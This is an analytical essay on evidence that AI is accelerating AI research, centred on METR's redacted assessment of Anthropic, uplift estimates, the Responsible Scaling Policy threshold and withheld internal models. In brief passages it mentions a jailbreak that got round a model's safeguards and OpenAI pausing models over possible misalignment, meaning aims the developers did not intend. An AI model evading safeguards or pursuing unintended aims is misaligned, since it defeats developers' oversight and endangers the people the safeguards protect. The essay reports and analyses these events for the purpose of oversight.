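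On the other hand, Kwa assumed that AI gives no help outside coding. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. His central estimate for coding agents alone was about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formulas, that would make Anthropic's overall progress about 1.4 times as fast.

Kwa did not find the shortfall comforting, because research inputs can grow quickly before AI's own contribution reaches a factor of two. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached about 3.5, research would go five times as fast under his formula, with AI responsible for only a factor of two.

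### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The outside investigation Greenblatt had wanted took place that autumn. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, at a level equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

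METR published its assessment on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's index, the AECI. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

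The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and varying that assumption produces the range from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the index alone can't establish that the pace doubled. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger.

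METR got a lower estimate, 1.4, when it included all developers' models, and it offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the lower estimate the less reliable of the two.

METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and gradable results, because benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks. Researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on and how to interpret ambiguous results, and a model could improve rapidly on the index without getting much better at either. AP (2026) made a broader claim than METR, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

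### What caused the acceleration

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It had Anthropic's internal compute figures, whereas outsiders had inferred Mythos's training compute from prices.

If larger training runs normally supply a third of progress, as Greenblatt thinks, they would have to supply four times as much as before to double the total. Each fourfold increase in training compute adds the same amount of progress, so this would take four such increases in place of one. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, then by this rough calculation it would have had to grow 256-fold a year. Such growth also fits poorly with Sam McCandlish's statement that most of 2026's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

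Even with training compute ruled out, the acceleration could have causes other than AI. Anthropic could have hired better researchers or found several good ideas close together. METR thought such factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but called this figure substantially uncertain.

The interviews offered some support for both kinds of cause. One researcher said that some experiments had never been worth the day or two of programming they needed, and that staff tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping.

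The investigators' 80% figure therefore deserves less confidence than their finding that progress had sped up. It depends on how they interpreted evidence that only they and Anthropic have seen, and people at the company with access to the same evidence disagree. It is still more informative than a staff poll, because METR could compare what employees said with the company's records.

### How much faster the researchers must be

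If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's formulas, that requires a serial labor acceleration of about 3.8, close to the fourfold figure that he thought very unlikely in the spring and said would radically shorten his timelines. If the estimate of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate, the same method gives a labor acceleration of only about two.

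Cotra estimated that labor has to rise about tenfold. She started from a full doubling in the pace of progress and reasoned that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, since training compute supplies the rest. She also assumed that labor and computing power contribute equally to research, so labor has to rise by the square of the research speed-up, or four to nine times.

She then allowed for ideas getting harder to find, which Greenblatt's formulas leave out. Suppose that after every two advances of a certain size, the next ones take twice the effort. A company that makes two a year can keep its pace by doubling its research effort annually through hiring and buying chips. If AI lets the company make four a year, the effort it needs quadruples annually. Hiring and chips still only double its effort each year, so AI's contribution to research effort also has to double every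 year to hold the faster pace. Anthropic had already been progressing faster for months, so Cotra thought the labor acceleration probably had to be higher than her first calculation suggested.

Cotra's figure is close to the one Anthropic's staff gave in October, when they said AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, but the match supports her estimate less than it seems to. The staff answered informal polls by clicking emoji in the company's chat system, and METR considered the results very loose evidence. The staff were also judging their own work, whereas Cotra was estimating how fast people would have to do everything if they had no AI.

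If the true labor acceleration were 12, overall progress would be 2.9 times as fast under Greenblatt's middle exponent, near the top of METR's range. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as Greenblatt thought they had in the spring, or harder problems already required much of the extra work, as Cotra argues, or both.

### The warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which dangers the company watches for and how it will respond. One threshold concerns "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI automating that research.

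Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the policy changes since the previous report. Brinsa writes that Anthropic publicly described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

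METR read the private version as part of its investigation. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models covered by the report, which included those up to 15 July, posed little risk of catastrophe, but it thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

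Anthropic then said in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had read only METR's public report, concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

The policy's wording partly supports her, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause. The baseline makes the case less clear. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI had much effect. If that rate was 20% above METR's average, for example, an acceleration of 1.9 would become about 1.6. The range of METR's estimates is also too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of how Anthropic described the uncertainty than as proof that Anthropic had reached the policy's threshold.

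Anthropic also has a more direct test of whether a model can substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an internal model, which the report calls Model 2, scored 62.8%. Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Skill at a researcher's job therefore doesn't rise steadily with each model, and a general index may not show sudden gains in it.

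### Tests on research work

OpenAI's November report on its own research measures how often its agents succeed at research tasks, which is narrower than the overall pace of research. On tasks of two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

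Doubling the success rate can more than double the time a researcher saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the attempt fails, the researcher does the task by hand. With a success rate of 23%, delegating cuts the expected time only from 3 hours to 2.8. At 46%, it falls to 2.1 hours, so the researcher is about 1.4 times as fast. A success rate of 79% would make the researcher about 2.7 times as fast, and a rate of 25% only about 1.1 times.

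These figures are much closer to Greenblatt's estimates from the spring than to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. They leave out some of the benefit, because people can correct an agent halfway through or run several at once. A failed attempt may also contain useful code. And if researchers gave better models harder tasks, the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. But the results give no sign that agents could do most of OpenAI's research without people.

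OpenAI's researchers still use the agents heavily. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and heavy use doesn't prove a large gain, but the company is short of chips and has reason not to waste them. OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

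Choosing experiments well may matter even more than running them quickly, because computing power limits how many a company can run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill separately. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a person designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent did all the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts.

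In Greenblatt's formula, getting 2.3 times as much out of the same computing power would multiply research output by about 1.5, even if nobody worked any faster. That would loosen the constraint that is supposed to stop research from speeding up as much as staff do. The gain also suggests a change since April, when Anthropic wrote that AI helped mainly with engineering rather than research judgment. Models' efficiency on the test had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the best models of that month were probably less than a third as efficient as the best human attempts.

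Eight tasks is a small sample, and the people at a leading AI company may choose better than recruited experts. The tasks also needed results that the testers could compare, whereas real researchers choose their own problems. In tests described by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found no use for them. This suggests that models are much weaker when nobody has set the goal for them.

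### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Faster research does not necessarily keep getting faster. Suppose a new generation of models doubles the pace of research. If the next equal improvement takes twice as much work as the last one, it will take just as long, and progress will stay steady. If it takes less than twice as much work, it will arrive sooner, and progress will speed up. If it takes more, progress will slow unless the company adds people or computing power.

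About six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) made the most detailed case that the loop is too weak. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself but estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, that returns to impressive scores diminish sharply, and that ideas get harder to find. He also argued that companies need exponentially more resources, and may need better AI as well, to maintain their pace. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

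METR's report challenges that last observation most directly. Naam wrote before METR had published any of Anthropic's internal data, which make a lasting change of pace look more likely than the public record did. A doubling over a year is the kind of early sign he had not seen, though it isn't runaway growth.

The report only partly challenges his point about resources. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute grew no faster than before. But its computing power was still growing exponentially, and it was still hiring. If its computing power and staff stopped growing, progress might slow even with much better AI. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against a sharp decline in returns soon, but not against a gradual one.

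His claim that real research is harder than benchmarks is almost unaffected, since METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks. OpenAI's results also support him, because an agent that fails at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks it receives still depends on people for most of a research project. TasteVal is the best evidence against him, because it suggests that models are learning to do part of the work that coding agents leave to people.

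Naam's argument and METR's finding also concern different quantities. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing, while Naam asked how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. A company could double its pace once by handing its programming to AI and then gain little more, because its researchers would still have to do everything else themselves. If programming took half of their time and more code could not substitute for any of the other work, even instant programming would only double their output. Kwa doubts that the limit is so strict, because a company facing it would have had little use for eight times as much code.

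The strength of the loop depends on the same disputed uplift figures. According to Anthropic's polls, AI made staff four times as fast in April and 12 times as fast in October. In Greenblatt's formula, that increase raises research speed by a factor of 1.8 in six months, which might well outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. His own estimate of the speedup in research engineering rose from 1.4 times at the start of 2026 to 1.6 times in spring, which raises research speed by at most 8%. On those numbers, the loop could sustain itself only if the difficulty of finding ideas grew very slowly.

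Cotra calculated that a simple extrapolation, in which each speed-up contributes to the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, but he doesn't expect an intelligence explosion. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. If the gains since late 2025 came from a one-time change in how researchers work, Anthropic's pace should stay near twice the old rate in 2027. If the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself, the pace should rise again even without faster growth in staff or computing power.

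## What public releases reveal when stronger models are withheld

Most people will have to rely on the models Anthropic releases to judge whether its pace rises again in 2027. These releases are an unreliable guide, because a company decides which models to sell, when to sell them, and how much computing power to use for each answer. In 2025 and 2026, the leading companies repeatedly had models stronger than anything the public could use.

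### Releases are product decisions

A company with hundreds of millions of users cares a great deal about the cost of each answer. It can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) and sell only the small one. It can also store the model's internal numbers less precisely, limit how long the model reasons, or send some questions to a cheaper model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. These measures save money but usually make the product somewhat less capable.

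Safeguards can also obscure what a released model can do. According to a June 2026 post by Masnick on the technology blog Techdirt, Claude Fable 5 redirected requests to an older model when it detected possible harmful intent. Someone testing Fable 5 on computer security may therefore have been measuring the older model.

A company can also get better results than its customers from the same model by making more attempts. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 5% of independent attempts, and a program can recognise a correct answer. A customer who pays for one attempt will see it fail 95% of the time, while a company that pays for a hundred will get at least one correct answer 99% of the time.

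The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the gap in computing power between AI companies and ordinary users at something like 10,000 times. That is about right for heavy users inside OpenAI. dprkay read from a company chart that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, probably at list prices. If a $20 monthly subscription bought $20 worth of computing, that would be 67 cents' worth a day, about 11,000 times less. Businesses that pay for each use can spend far more than a subscriber, so the gap is smaller for them.

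### The olympiad models of 2025

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, within the contestants' nine-hour time limit. OpenAI's was reportedly a language model with extra reinforcement learning. OpenAI already had a stronger mathematical model, which it would not release for months, when it launched GPT-5 a few weeks later and critics called GPT-5 a sign of stagnation.

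GPT-5 may not have understated OpenAI's progress at everything. The olympiad models were probably very expensive to run, and tdko doubted at the time that skill in mathematics was closely linked to skill at long coding tasks. But tdko used the olympiad to guess which company was ahead. Google's solutions were more polished, so tdko supposed that Google had reached gold standard earlier, and expected Google's next model to beat OpenAI's at fixing software bugs. OpenAI's "code red" over Gemini 3 that winter suggests tdko was right to take Google seriously. However, tdko also expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year, but within four months Claude Opus 4.5 had more than twice GPT-5's time horizon by METR's original estimates.

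### Nine weeks without Mythos

Mythos Preview is a clearer case, because Anthropic published its scores while withholding the model from the public. From 7 April 2026, only a small group of organisations could use it, to find and repair security flaws. Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, stayed on the company's old trend, and the public could not use a Mythos-class model until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. During those nine weeks, anyone who tested only public models would have seen steady progress.

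The apparent pace of progress also depends on which date is used. If we count to the announcement of Mythos, Anthropic made as much progress in two months as it would have made in six at the old pace. If we count to the release of Fable 5, and assume it was no better than Mythos Preview, the same gain took four months, so the pace was only one and a half times the old one.

The public trend may have depended on the model that Anthropic withheld. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic could have distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos. If so, the Opus models might have fallen below their trend without Mythos, and Opus 4.7 being on trend is weak evidence about whether Mythos helped. By November, dprkay found that the Opus models were gaining about 35 points a year on Anthropic's index, compared with 27 to 29 for the larger Mythos models, and thought the Opus models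 might be catching up by learning from Mythos.

Governments can withhold models too. Days after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic shut off access to it and Mythos 5 because the US government had imposed export controls on them. Masnick reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

### What internal models add to the trend

Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump in scores at Mythos. With the unreleased models on METR's chart included, scores kept rising after the jump, and faster than before it. Those models have less effect on the estimated size of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models gave an acceleration of about 1.7 times, and adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. METR's interval for the second figure, 1.5 to 2.8, includes the first.

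Wildeford concludes that outsiders underestimate how fast AI is improving, because they can see the acceleration only if they count the internal models. He is clearly right that they underestimate how capable the best models are. Whether they also underestimate the pace depends on how the delay between internal use and release changes. If a company always releases a model three months after its staff get it, outsiders see the same pace of progress, three months late. If the delay lengthens from one month to four over a year, they see only nine months of progress in that year, and the pace looks a quarter slower than it is. Even a constant delay hides a recent acceleration until the company releases the first models that show it.

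The gap in ability between internal and public models can be small. dprkay noticed that two internal models on METR's chart have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that Anthropic's speed-up was visible without its internal models. Anthropic's rate of improvement on Epoch's public index roughly doubled in late 2025. The industry's rate had also roughly doubled in 2024, but OpenAI's models drove that increase, and Anthropic's showed no speed-up at the time. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, so the two doublings don't combine into a fourfold speed-up of the frontier. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's change shouldn't be the same boost from large-scale reinforcement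 learning on reasoning, only later.

This is a serious alternative to the view that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the later boost would have to come from doing much more of this training rather than from starting it. METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI might show which explanation is right, but Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted them.

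Internal data can also make progress look slower. Naam found that the tasks models could reliably complete inside OpenAI and Google were more than 100 times shorter than the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. These figures come from models doing the companies' own work, rather than from the scores of unreleased models that Wildeford discusses.

### The lull of August 2026

Few frontier models appeared in the weeks before 19 August 2026, when Siegler (2026) described the field as "sort of paused" in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* The White House was planning to vet the most capable models before wide release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a standards body to test them, and employees of the leading companies were calling for slower development. Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back. OpenAI also said it was pausing development of some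 models while it dealt with possible misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Siegler also gave less flattering explanations. The companies might want rules that kept out competitors, want to cut their spending before selling shares to the public, or have run out of computing power. Siegler did not list a technical plateau, but it would have looked much the same from outside, since in each case there are few new models to test.

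Later releases can help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a company's models normally gain two points a month, and it releases nothing for four months. The table shows how many points higher its later models would score than the last one it released before the gap.

| What happened during the gap | First model after the gap | Model four months later |
|---|---|---|
| The company kept improving its models but did not release them | 8 points | 16 points |
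| The company stopped development, then resumed | about 0 | 8 points |
| The company's methods stopped working | about 0 | about 0 |

A big gain in the first new model rules out a plateau, but a small one could come from either a plateau or a real pause in development, since the two would look the same at first.

The lull ended on 1 September with the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra followed two days later. On Anthropic's index, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5, which had come out 84 days earlier. At its old pace, the company would have gained about 3.5 points in that time, and at the faster pace METR estimated, it would have gained 6.7. An unreleased Claude model from August was already about six points above Fable 5. Anthropic's models therefore kept improving through the lull, probably faster than they had before late 2025.

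OpenAI's case is less clear. GPT-6 Astra only matched its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's composite index, which would fit a pause or a plateau, but it was far better at attacking software. dprkay dismisses Astra's index score as clearly silly. dprkay also reads OpenAI's chart as showing that AI use per researcher doubled between 10 July and 15 August. That suggests research was continuing, though researchers can use a model more without the model improving.

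Results from other countries would help too, because American vetting would not stop a Chinese company from releasing a model, whereas a limit on what current methods can do should affect everyone. But this test works only for companies that have reached the frontier, since those behind it can keep catching up during a plateau. Kinniment and colleagues provide later evidence from public models. In their November tests, they still found abilities relevant to AI research improving rapidly.

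### What METR could not publish

Outside evaluators can see some of what companies withhold, but they can't always share it. METR agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from its November assessment. In return, METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

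The missing material bears directly on the disputed points. Mowshowitz reports that it includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's finding that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher's favoured explanation appears in the public version only as "redacted non-AI factor", so readers can't judge how plausible it is.

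Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers of the unredacted report might therefore disagree too.

METR's access was also limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR conceded that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

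METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 for the September launch depended even more on Anthropic. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests of its own, during ten business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, also relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see.

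### Companies with something to sell

A company can answer any disappointing release by saying that it has a better model it hasn't released, and outsiders cannot immediately refute this. Such claims can also help sell products and shares. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, arrived on the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic has said that it may soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which an investor could read as a warning or as a reason to buy.

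Mythos drew the same suspicion in April. Masnick thought the restricted release was probably somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution, and had heard from people in the industry that the model was good and useful but "not magical".

But Anthropic also has reasons not to exaggerate. Misleading investors in a share filing carries legal risks, and passing the threshold would invite more scrutiny. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was also less alarming about acceleration than the private one. The redacted report doesn't look like ordinary marketing either, since a company that only wanted to impress investors would have reason to publish its most striking evidence.

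Claims about unreleased models also become easier to test with time. Fable 5.2, released in November, scores higher on Anthropic's index than the unreleased Claude model from August. Outsiders can test Fable 5.2 themselves, so they no longer have to take Anthropic's word that it can build a model of roughly that strength. They still can't check when Anthropic first had such a model, which forecasters need to know to tell whether progress is accelerating.

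Some people want legislators to obtain the evidence now. Mowshowitz urged Congress to get METR's full report and whatever else Anthropic knows, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. In Britain, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

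The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but said Anthropic could still show them to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.
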